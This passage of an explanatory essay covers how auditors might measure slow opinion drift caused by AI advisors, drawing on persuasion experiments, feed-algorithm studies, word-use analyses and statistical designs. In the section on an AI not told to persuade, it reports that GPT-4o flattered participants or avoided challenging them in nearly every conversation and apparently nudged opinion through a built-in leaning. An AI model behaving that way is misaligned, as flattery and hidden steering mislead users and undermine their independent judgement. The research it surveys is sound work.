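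A change in opinion counts as drift only if it lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. One conversation with an AI therefore has a small effect that lasts for months. These effects might add up in people who consult an AI advisor every week, or those people might hear the same arguments again and move no further. An experiment with a single conversation cannot show which of these happens.

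Opinions may also be a poor guide to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to take actions such as signing a real petition with their own name and email address. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. In their own study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither group's donations differed detectably from the control group's.

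In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Their experiments, run during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, found larger effects on people's preferences than television-style video advertising typically has. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to Fabio Giglietto's summary of the study. Because each side has an advocate, auditors have to specify which effect they are estimating. If each AI moved its listeners three points toward its candidate, the two groups would end up six points apart, twice the effect of either AI.

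Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns. The effect could be larger or smaller there. Knowing the AI's aim may have made participants more guarded, but researchers also paid them to stay for the whole conversation, which many voters would have left early.

### When nobody tells the AI to persuade

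An ordinary advisor has no instruction to argue for a congestion charge, so *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that wasn't told to persuade. The study divided 616 British participants into four groups. Three groups talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In two of these, the AI had to maintain a position, one way or the other, and in the third it had no assigned position. The fourth, a control group, recorded their views without talking to an AI, so the comparison removes any effect of thinking the question over out loud.

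On a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far), the AI that maintained "not far enough" moved opinions 0.96 points towards that view. The AI that maintained "too far" moved them 0.38 points towards "too far". The AI with no position moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". This last result matters most for drift, because the AI simply discussed the question and still shifted its users one way. But the effect is small and comes from one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

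The participants' impressions would not have revealed this. They found the AI about equally persuasive whichever position it took, although one version had more than twice the effect of another. The AI also flattered participants or avoided challenging them in nearly every conversation. This behavior was associated with how much they liked the conversation but not with how far their opinions moved.

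It is unclear whether the 0.37-point shift was steering. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o has a built-in leaning, and they found that its arguments were evasive when it had to defend the opposite position. But they acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far. In that case, an even-handed advisor could have produced the same shift, and some of it would be learning.

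### Repeated conversations

People consult real advisors for months, but few experiments last that long, and those that do often lack a control group that doesn't use AI. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with an AI about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four models. The design can therefore show whether one model changes minds more than another, but not whether any of them changes minds compared with no AI. If all four had moved everybody five points in the same direction, the study would have found no difference between them. The researchers also asked participants how much their opinions had changed, which people may not know.

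Another problem with long studies is that people drop out. In *Talk2AI*, 29% of the 2,644 people who registered were in the final dataset. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but if sceptical users of one model get bored and leave, the remaining group will look more convinced even if nobody's opinion has changed.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI every day for five days. For some, the AI could draw on earlier conversations or on a questionnaire about them, but in what the researchers called the control condition, it could not. This is a sound way to measure how personalisation affects things such as how much people confide in an AI. The researchers attribute several changes over the week mainly to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but no group answered the same daily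 questions without talking to an AI, so some of the change could come from the routine of the study. An auditor who reads "control group" in a report should always ask what that group did instead.

### Switching an algorithm on and off

The best evidence from controlled comparisons lasting weeks comes from social media. In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic one, which reordered those posts and added others. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. The researchers assigned half of each group to switch feeds and the other half to stay, so they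 could test both what happens when people start using the algorithm and what happens when they stop.

Starting made a difference. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, people who switched to the algorithm were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
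- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky

On the same three questions, people who stopped using the algorithm differed from those who stayed on it by about one point or less, well within what chance would produce. The group that could stop was three times as large as the group that could start, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the result. Neither starting nor stopping changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one.

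The researchers then looked for the reason, using a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists, and 58% fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched to it also began to follow more conservative accounts, especially activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Long-time users of the algorithm had presumably already followed more of these accounts, and they continued to follow them after switching to the chronological feed.

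This explanation is good but not certain, because the people who started using the algorithm differed from those who stopped. The algorithm was X's default, so users on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen that feed, and they were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the contrast between starting and stopping remained. They acknowledge that a trait they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of it. A stronger test would give the algorithm to people who had never used it, then remove it from a random half after some months.

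An audit that withdraws an AI advisor from people who already use it can find no effect even though the advisor has changed their opinions. This may also explain why researchers saw no change in attitudes when they switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. For example, an advisor might have raised support for the congestion charge among its users from 50% to 56%. An auditor then removes it from a random half of them for seven weeks. If those people remember its arguments, still read the websites it recommended and have joined a cycling group it suggested, support will be 56% in both halves. The auditor will correctly report that seven more weeks of the advisor had no effect, but the experiment will not have measured the six-point rise that the advisor caused earlier.

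The follow-ups on persuasion suggest that some influence wears off, since most of the effect of a single conversation was gone within ten months. A long withdrawal might therefore reveal some of the influence that a short one misses. But even a long withdrawal may never reveal influence that has changed people's habits, so an auditor would do better to start with people who haven't yet used the advisor. Such people are becoming scarce and are older on average than chatbot users, so the results of an experiment on them may not apply well to everyone else.

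### When the control group moves too

Suppose the auditor does find enough new users, gives a random half of them the advisor and waits two years. Support for the charge rises by 6 points among those given the advisor. They also argue about traffic with their friends, many of whom are in the control group, and support in that group rises by 4 points. The measured effect is 6 − 4 = 2 points.

If support would otherwise have stayed the same, the advisor raised it by 6 points among users and 4 points among non-users, so the 2-point difference between the groups badly understates its effect. In a country where half the population uses the advisor, national support has risen by 5 points. An auditor who credits it with 2 points among users and none among non-users will conclude that it raised national support by 1 point, and will look for other causes of the remaining 4.

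The more readily an opinion spreads from users to their friends in the control group, the more the experiment underestimates the advisor's effect. If the friends moved the same 6 points as the users, the experiment would show no effect, even if the advisor had shifted the entire country. The experiment can also overestimate the effect. If users annoyed their friends so much by talking about the charge that the friends turned against it by 2 points, the measured effect would be 8. The advisor can also influence both groups through the media and politics. A newspaper columnist who uses it may reach thousands of people in both groups, and politicians may change their message once they think that opinion has moved.

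The short experiments above largely avoid this problem, because participants are usually strangers who answer questions before they can talk to anyone. But a study long enough to observe drift also gives influence time to spread from person to person.

### Small effects need huge groups

Spillover has another cost, because smaller differences are much harder to detect. The usual standard is a study with 80% power, meaning that it would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the effect were real, at the customary 5% significance level. To detect a difference d between two groups on a yes-or-no question where a share p says yes, the number of people needed in each group is about:

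n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a half-point difference around an even split, d is 0.005 and n is 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.000025, or about 157,000 people in each group. Detecting a six-point difference requires only about 1,090 per group. Because d is squared, a difference one-third as large requires nine times as many people, so if spillover reduces 6 points to 2, each group needs about 9,800. Detecting the 0.3-point gain that could decide a very close race would require 436,000 people in each group.

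People's opinions differ mainly because they differed before the study began, so the auditor can remove much of the noise by measuring opinion beforehand and adjusting for it. The sample needed then shrinks to 1 − r² of its original size, where r is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. In the control group of the voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, r was 0.94, which would cut the sample by 88%.

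| True difference | No earlier measurement | r = 0.7 | r = 0.94 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 points | 1,090 per group | 560 | 130 |
| 2 points | 9,800 per group | 5,000 | 1,140 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 per group | 80,000 | 18,300 |

Researchers studying drift shouldn't count on 0.94, because those participants answered the same question twice within one session, on an 11-point scale. Over two years, people change their minds for many reasons, and yes-or-no answers are less precise than ratings on a scale. Asking for people's opinions beforehand can also affect the result, because people who have just stated an opinion may feel bound to stick to it. Frantzi and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding their question among others on climate change and social media.

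A finer scale helps too, because ratings from 0 to 100 usually vary less between people than yes-or-no answers, which can only be 0 or 100. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that tailoring the AI's arguments to the individual added 0.43 points to their effect, give or take about 0.2. Their whole sample was very large for the field, but it was half the size of one of the two groups that a simple yes-or-no study would need to detect a half-point shift.

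### Whole towns and permanent control groups

The standard remedy for spillover is to randomise groups of people who influence one another. In the congestion-charge case, a lottery could decide which towns get the advisor. If half the residents of those towns use it, and support rises by 6 points among users and 4 points among non-users, average support there rises by 5 points. Support doesn't change in towns without the advisor, so the difference between the two groups of towns is 5 points, the advisor's full effect on a town.

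A second lottery within the towns that get the advisor could decide which residents may use it. The auditor might then find that, relative to people in the other towns, users moved 6 points and non-users moved 4. This design measures the spillover and removes the error it causes, but it does not account for influence that crosses town boundaries. If national newspapers pick up the advisor's arguments and support in the other towns rises by 1 point, the estimated average effect in the advisor's towns falls from 5 points to 4.

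The drawback is that people in the same town resemble each other, so interviewing more of them soon stops helping and the auditor needs more towns instead. Suppose support for the charge varies between towns with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even if the auditor interviewed every resident, detecting a half-point effect would take 7.85 × 2 × 5² ÷ 0.5², or 1,570 towns in each group. If the auditor had also polled every town earlier, and the earlier and later results had a correlation of 0.95, the number would fall to about 150. A five-point effect would take only 16 towns in each group, even without the earlier poll. Town-level experiments are therefore practical for finding large effects of an advisor on public opinion but nearly hopeless for small ones.

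They also need someone who can keep an advisor out of a town. In practice only the company can do this, and residents could still turn to a competitor. The ethical difficulties are at least as serious. Frantzi and colleagues obtained consent from their 616 participants, explained the study to them afterwards and gave them further reading. Nobody can do that for a whole town, including the neighbours who never used the advisor but whose opinions moved by 4 points. If the auditor's suspicions are right, the experiment may also change the result of a local election, and the people who lose it never agreed to take part. Towns without the advisor also miss whatever help it gives with homework, forms and medical questions.

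A company could avoid some of these problems by turning away a small random share of new customers for several years and using them as a control group. This can detect slow effects, and it avoids the problem with the X experiment because it begins before these customers have used the advisor. One per cent of 100 million new customers would be a million people, enough to detect a half-point shift.

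But over several years, many of those people would go elsewhere for advice. If 60% of them start using a rival advisor with the same leaning, the difference between the groups shrinks to 40% of its original size, and detecting it takes a sample more than six times as large. The study then measures the effect of this advisor compared with whatever people use instead. A regulator may want to know exactly that about one company, but the comparison will miss a push that all the companies' products share. A control group that makes up 1% of the population also lives among the other 99%. The longer the study runs, the more its members will get their opinions from people who use the advisor, so the gap between the groups may close even as opinion shifts across the whole country.

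It is also hard to justify refusing someone a useful tool for years to study traffic policy. A waiting list is fairer because everyone gets access eventually, but the comparison ends once they have it. The company could instead give everybody the advisor and keep a random group on an older version. That deprives people of much less and would show whether an update had moved opinion, but it would not reveal a leaning that the old version already had.

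All of these designs have to start early. A company that wants a control group of people who have never used its advisor must choose the group before launch, and towns can serve as a comparison only while some of them still lack the advisor. An auditor who arrives after most of the country has used the advisor for two years can still run a lottery, but only to study what happens from then on.

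## What would opinion have been without the advisor?

An auditor who arrives too late to run a lottery has to estimate the counterfactual baseline from how opinion moved at other times, in other places or on other questions. Each method assumes something about how opinion would have moved without the advisor. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, and interviewing more people won't fix it.

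### Projecting the old trend

The simplest method needs only old polls. Suppose support for the congestion charge was 47%, 48%, 49% and 50% in the four annual polls up to the advisor's launch. The auditor draws a straight line through those results and extends it by two years, to 52%. If pollsters found 56% support two years after the launch, the estimated effect is 4 points.

The key assumption is that the old trend would have continued. If petrol prices rose sharply after the launch, the auditor will attribute any effect of that rise on opinion to the advisor. Even if the trend would have continued, the auditor knows it only roughly. With 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error on the projected 52% is 5.1 points, compared with 3.1 for a single poll, because an error in the slope shifts the projection more the further the line is extended. After including the error in the final poll,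 the estimated effect is 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6.

### Comparing places that got access at different times

Suppose instead that the company launched the advisor in one region two years before another. Over those two years, support rose from 48% to 55% in the early-access region and from 47% to 50% in the later one. The auditor takes the later region's 3-point rise as an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Without the advisor, the early region would then have reached 51%, so the estimated effect is 4 points:

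(55 − 48) − (50 − 47) = 4

Statisticians call this difference-in-differences. The regions do not have to start at the same level. If the early region has always liked the charge a little more because its people are younger, that difference appears in both of its polls and cancels out. A rise in petrol prices also cancels out if it shifts opinion equally in both regions. The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the treatment, the outcome would have changed in the same way in both groups (*Synthetic Parallel Trends*, 2025).

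This assumption fails if the regions were already diverging. Companies rarely choose where to launch at random, and a young, well-connected city may be growing more supportive of congestion charges anyway. Suppose that in the two years before the launch, support had risen from 44% to 48% in the early region and from 45% to 47% in the later one. The early region was then already gaining 2 points more than the later one every two years. If that had continued, support in the early region would have reached 53% without the advisor, and the true effect would be 2 points, half the estimate.

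Auditors can check earlier polls for divergence, but they may miss it. With 1,000 people in each of the four polls, the margin of error on a difference-in-differences is 6.2 points, so a 2-point divergence would usually go undetected. The 4-point effect would not be distinguishable from zero either. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, recommends that researchers report how large a divergence their check could have detected and how much their conclusion depends on the trends being parallel. For example, if no earlier two-year period shows a divergence of more than 1 point, the auditor might assume that it stayed within 1 point after the launch, which puts the effect between 3 and 5 points. The divergence would have to be 4 points to account for the whole estimate.

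Spillover distorts this comparison too. Suppose people in the later region read posts that others wrote with the advisor's help, and those posts caused 2 points of the region's 3-point rise. Without them, support there would have risen by only 1 point, so the right baseline for the early region is 49% and the advisor's effect there is 6 points. If the regions were also diverging as before, the two errors would cancel out and the estimate of 4 points would be correct, but the auditor could not know this.

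The same method can compare people instead of places. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses browsing logs to compare households that had started using ChatGPT with households that had not yet done so. But people may take up a chatbot because their needs have changed, and those new needs could alter how they search the web anyway. The study therefore uses a change made on 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. Households that already used ChatGPT anonymously all gained the feature on a date they could not choose. The study measured their use of ordinary search engines, but an auditor could put opinion questions to households with similar logs.

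Researchers have already used difference-in-differences to detect a newspaper's slow influence on political opinion. After the Hillsborough football disaster of 1989, people in Merseyside boycotted The Sun, a tabloid hostile to the EU. Daily sales there fell from an estimated 55,000 to 12,000, according to The London Economic. Using three decades of opinion data, Foos and Bischof concluded in *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* that the boycott had made people in Merseyside less hostile to the EU. However, many readers switched to The Mirror, so the study measures the effect of one newspaper compared with another. The disaster may also have changed local politics in ways unrelated to what people read.

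### Building a comparison from several places

Sometimes no single region resembles the early region, but a weighted average of several regions does. In the synthetic control method, the auditor takes regions without the advisor and gives each a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. The auditor chooses the weights so that the weighted average follows the early region as closely as possible before the launch. The same weighted average after the launch is the baseline.

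| Support for the charge | Three years before launch | Two years before | One year before | At launch | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early-access region | 42% | 44% | 46% | 48% | 55% |
| Region A | 45% | 48% | 51% | 54% | 61% |
| Region B | 39% | 40% | 41% | 42% | 45% |
| Half A, half B | 42% | 44% | 46% | 48% | 53% |

An equal mixture of A and B has followed the early region, although neither has alone. The estimated effect is 55 − 53 = 2 points, the same as when the auditor allowed for the earlier divergence.

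This assumes that a mixture that matched the early region before the launch would have kept matching it without the advisor. Four polls are too few to justify much confidence in that, because with enough regions to choose from, some mixture will fit four numbers by luck. The method also assumes that the advisor has not influenced opinion in A or B. To judge whether a gap of 2 points is unusual, the auditor can repeat the calculation for each region that did not get the advisor, as if it had. If many of them also show gaps that large, the gap in the early region is weak evidence that the advisor changed opinion there.

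### Words that ChatGPT put into speech

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since updated with recordings up to April 2026) is the most thorough use of synthetic control on an AI advisor. It tests whether ChatGPT has changed the words people use when they talk. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words far more than people do. After GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" were about 380 times higher than before.

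Such words had already spread through writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 15 million abstracts in PubMed, a medical database. The analysis implies that at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024 had passed through a language model. But a scientist can paste "delve" into an abstract without adopting the word, so Yakura and colleagues studied unscripted speech, where people have to produce the words themselves.

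They gathered 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 onwards. They discarded those without a real conversation, then used a classifier trained on human ratings to remove those that sounded scripted. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. They transcribed everything with the same software. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its transcription system and not because people were hesitating more.

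To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers needed words whose use ChatGPT had not affected. They excluded the 20 words closest to "delve" in meaning, because people who start saying "delve" may say "explore" less. They then kept the half of the remaining vocabulary that ChatGPT's editing had affected least. They picked the 100 of these words whose use had risen and fallen most like that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release, and weighted them to match its use, usually giving weight to only a handful.

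Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than this baseline predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The researchers repeated the analysis for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured it, and none produced as strong a result. The estimates for "delve" were 32% for education podcasts, 31% for business, 9% for a sample of all kinds and −7% for sports. The evidence is therefore strong for people who talk about technology but weak for others.

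Other checks support the link to ChatGPT. Of the 36 words it favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their baselines, 13 of them clearly. Eight became less common, two clearly. When the researchers moved the supposed release date to each of 28 earlier months, the favoured words showed no acceleration. They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary. A chatbot can therefore change how people speak within minutes, though the experiment can't show how much of the change in podcasts happened this way.

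Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the last six months of recordings, it was 15% below the baseline in science and technology and 35% below in the general sample. By then the word had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less. An auditor who compared only 2022 with 2026 would have missed the rise and might have concluded that ChatGPT made people say "delve" less.

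*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller follow-up, is less conclusive. It compared 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI became moderately more common as a group, while their synonyms hardly changed. The use of "delve" rose by 47%, but with only roughly 30 occurrences before and 50 after, the increase was not statistically significant. The supposed AI word "realm" became significantly rarer. The mix of speakers also changed, with Lex Fridman's podcast supplying about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no counterfactual and that many of these words were already becoming more common. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues) also found more AI-style words in machine-learning conference talks,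 although speakers may have used AI to script their talks.

### Why opinions are harder to trace than words

ChatGPT's use of "delve" was so distinctive that researchers could first list the words it used unusually often and then look for them in speech. Support for a congestion charge can't be traced to chatbots in this way, because plenty of people held that view for their own reasons before any chatbot existed to express it. Such support also has many more rival causes than the use of "delve" does, including political campaigns and the price of petrol.

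The comparison is also harder to build. A study of word use can draw on thousands of English words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, but a study of opinion has only a country's limited number of regions to compare. An auditor could instead compare support for the charge with a mixture of views on other topics, such as dentistry, zoos and school uniforms. But the views that have moved most like it in the past are probably those on transport and the environment, and an advisor that influences support for the charge may well influence those too.

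Podcasts recorded in 2019 still exist, so researchers can count a word in them that nobody thought to study at the time, but they can't go back and ask people in 2019 a question that pollsters left out.

Researchers can use old texts to estimate what opinion was before an advisor's release. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied 6.9 million posts and comments on Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each one from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. They then compared the change in scores after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the change after the same date in 2021. This difference-in-differences design uses the previous year as the control and assumes that, without ChatGPT,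 scores would have changed by the same amount in both winters.

After the release, comments by liberals moved 0.003 further left and those by conservatives 0.003 further right. Wang and colleagues calculate that even a shift this small would take a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile. Most of the ideological shift came from people who seldom posted, and their comments also became longer and more like AI text.

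The two winters differed in that the United States held midterm elections three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Wang and colleagues checked whether this mattered by repeating the analysis with false release dates, including election day, and found no rise in polarisation. But when they moved the release six months earlier, people who seldom posted shifted in the opposite direction. A false date should produce no shift, so something other than ChatGPT can evidently move these scores.

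Wang and colleagues also stress that they measured people's posts, not their beliefs. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write a reply may post a more liberal comment without becoming more liberal. The use of "delve" in scientific abstracts raises the same problem, but for political opinions there is no equally convenient record of unscripted speech.

### Bans, outages and new versions

A sudden interruption can replace a lottery if its timing is unrelated to opinion. The auditor compares people who lost the advisor with similar people who kept it, and assumes that nothing else affected only one group at the same time.

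The best-known case is Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 after the data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. Access returned four weeks later. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, apparently because people found ways round the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports a jump in Italian searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location. If half the users regain access this way, a comparison between countries will show only about half the effect of losing it.

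No published study appears to have measured how the Italian ban, or any other interruption in access to a chatbot, affected political attitudes. Such research is feasible. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024) studied the EU's ban on certain media outlets by comparing the slant of tweets in five EU countries with that of tweets in Britain and Switzerland, where the ban did not apply. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a two-week randomised experiment with 625 ChatGPT users, but its main outcome was loneliness.

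Even a good study of the Italian ban would have revealed little about drift, because the ban lasted only four weeks and ChatGPT had been public for only four months. The experiment on X's feed also suggests that an algorithm's effects on people can last after it is removed. Outages are even shorter than the ban. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) mentions a failure at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that took ChatGPT offline in November 2025. Such an outage might show what people post without help, but it would reveal little about what they would have believed without two years of advice.

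A new version of the advisor is more promising because it changes what people hear and stays in place. If the new version is more favourable to the charge, and support starts to rise faster among users than among non-users on the date of the change, the auditor has some evidence of an effect. Researchers have used version changes to look for a loss of diversity in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. This method misses any leaning that the versions share, as does a control group kept on an older version. It works best when opinion responds quickly.

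### Drift too slow for the polls

Suppose the advisor raises support for the charge by a tenth of a percentage point a month. Nobody would notice the change in a year, but it would reach 12 points in ten. Two polls of 1,000 people would have to be 44 months apart before the drift equalled the margin of error on the difference between them. If nothing else moved opinion, monthly polls of the same size would have an 80% chance of detecting the trend after 29 polls.

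But the auditor has to show that support is rising faster than it would have anyway, and the only evidence of the old trend may be a few polls from before the launch. The table shows the margin of error on a projection of that trend from the four annual polls described earlier and from 48 monthly polls.

| Years since launch | Total drift | Margin with four annual polls | Margin with 48 monthly polls |
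| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.4 points | ±5.1 | ±1.6 |
| 5 | 6 points | ±9.1 | ±2.7 |
| 10 | 12 points | ±16.0 | ±4.7 |

With only four annual polls, which can't be improved now, waiting longer doesn't help detect the drift. The drift adds 1.2 points a year, but the margin of uncertainty eventually grows by about 1.4 points a year, so the drift never exceeds the margin.

The table makes monthly polls look good enough, but it counts only sampling error and assumes that opinion would otherwise have followed a straight line. Suppose unrelated events move support up or down by a random amount each year, typically 2 points. Over ten years, these changes would typically add up to about 6 points, with a 95% range of more than 12 in either direction. A 12-point drift would then be within the range of ordinary change, even if the old trend were known perfectly. The old trend also becomes less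 relevant every year, as new voters replace old ones and cities build tram lines, and by 2032 opinions on traffic from 2019 to 2022 will be a poor guide to what people would have thought without AI.

A comparison group could help remove the effects of many of those shared events, but only until the advisor's influence spreads to that group. When drift is slow, the auditor also has no sudden change to look for. Yakura and colleagues could connect "delve" to ChatGPT partly because use of the word accelerated soon after ChatGPT's release. If an advisor raised support for an opinion by a tenth of a point a month, the rise would look much like one that happened without it.

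A study that detects no change must therefore state how small a change it could have detected. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimates a 5.1% rise in posts asking for information, which is not distinguishable from zero, and rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. It can't rule out the 2.6% fall reported in an earlier publication, because its design could not reliably detect one so small. Another group of communities in the study had been declining steadily since 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, so anyone who simply compared their activity before and after the release would have wrongly blamed ChatGPT for the decline.

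### What to record now

Every baseline here depends on records that people made without knowing how they would later be used. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) could examine how Swiss attitudes to AI changed around ChatGPT's launch because its survey had two waves. For most other questions, there is no earlier survey of the same people.

The most useful record would come from asking a large panel the same questions, with the same wording, every few months. The questions should cover many subjects, including some that nobody argues about yet, because an auditor in 2035 may need a baseline for one of them. The survey should also record which respondents don't use AI, while such people are still easy to find. In September 2025, 53% of Americans said they never used language models to inform themselves about politics, according to Verasight's *Few Americans use large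 language models to get political information*.

Self-reports of AI use are not enough, because people may read an AI summary or an AI-written post without realising it. Anderson and colleagues say that a firmer causal claim about speech would require researchers to follow speakers over time and document how much AI language they encounter. For opinions, researchers would need logs of which advisor each panel member used, when, and on what subjects. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call for collecting conversations over long periods and measuring how users change. They warn that people may behave differently if they know researchers are logging their conversations, and that such logs raise privacy and surveillance problems. The people who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse.

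The logs are of limited use unless the auditor also knows what the advisor was like at the time. Companies would have to keep a dated copy of each version, along with its instructions and settings and a record of who received it and when. Yakura and colleagues could measure how strongly several generations of GPT models favoured "delve" because they could still run them. An auditor can't test how a deleted model responds to questions about congestion charges. As a cheaper safeguard, outsiders could put a fixed set of questions to each advisor every week and store the answers, though these would not show how it responded to users who had talked to it for months.

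An auditor without such records might ask an AI model to simulate the missing public, but would then have to trust that model. Even a panel that started tomorrow would have a baseline of opinions formed after nearly four years of ChatGPT.

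## What would people think if they had balanced information?

Suppose the auditor has established that the advisor raised support for the congestion charge from 50% to 56%. To judge whether the public learned anything, the auditor needs a different baseline, which is what people would think with good, balanced information. If 60% of them would support the charge, the advisor has moved opinion towards the informed view. If only 45% would, the advisor has moved opinion away from it, and learning is a much less likely explanation.

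Political theorists use a similar idea to define people's interests. Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) quotes Jane Mansbridge, who equates interests with the preferences people would have "if their information were perfect". This information includes what they would know after living with the results of each choice. Nobody has such information, so researchers have to approximate it.

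### Simulating an informed public

The cheapest approximation needs only a survey that also tests what respondents know. Researchers compare well-informed and less informed people who are otherwise alike, then predict what everyone would think if they knew as much as the best informed. For the congestion charge, a survey might find this:

| Group | Share of the population | Support for the charge |
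| --- | --- | --- |
| Less informed drivers | 40% | 45% |
| Well-informed drivers | 10% | 55% |
| Less informed non-drivers | 30% | 65% |
| Well-informed non-drivers | 20% | 65% |

Overall support is 56%. If less informed drivers thought like well-informed ones, support would be 60%. An auditor who polled only well-informed people would get 62%, because a smaller share of them drive.

Real studies adjust for many characteristics at once, typically with a model of this form:

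P(support) = F(a + b·x + k × (c + d·x))

Here x stands for a person's characteristics, such as age, income and religion, and k for their knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1. F turns the total into a probability. The researchers estimate a, b, c and d from the survey, and d lets the effect of knowledge vary with a person's characteristics. They then set k to 1 for everybody, leave x unchanged, and average the predictions.

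In *The Irrational Electorate*, Larry Bartels describes using this approach in 1996 to study the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. The popular vote differed from the simulated vote of a fully informed electorate by an average of three percentage points, enough to swing a close election. Incumbents generally did substantially better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats did slightly better. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) applied the same idea to policy questions from surveys in 1988 and 1992. He found that opinion surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society, because political knowledge is low on average and some groups have much less of it than others.

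People don't become well informed at random. Well-informed drivers may support the charge because they are the sort of people who read about transport, trust experts or cycle at weekends. If so, other drivers could learn the same facts and still oppose it. Adjusting for age and income can't fully correct for differences in cycling if the survey didn't cover it. The same problem arises when comparing people who chose to use a chatbot with people who didn't.

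General political knowledge is also a poor measure of whether people know the relevant facts. Bartels notes that most strong Democrats in a 1988 survey said inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Such partisan mistakes are often most common among people who do well on political knowledge tests, so a simulation that gave everybody the views of the well informed could spread their errors too.

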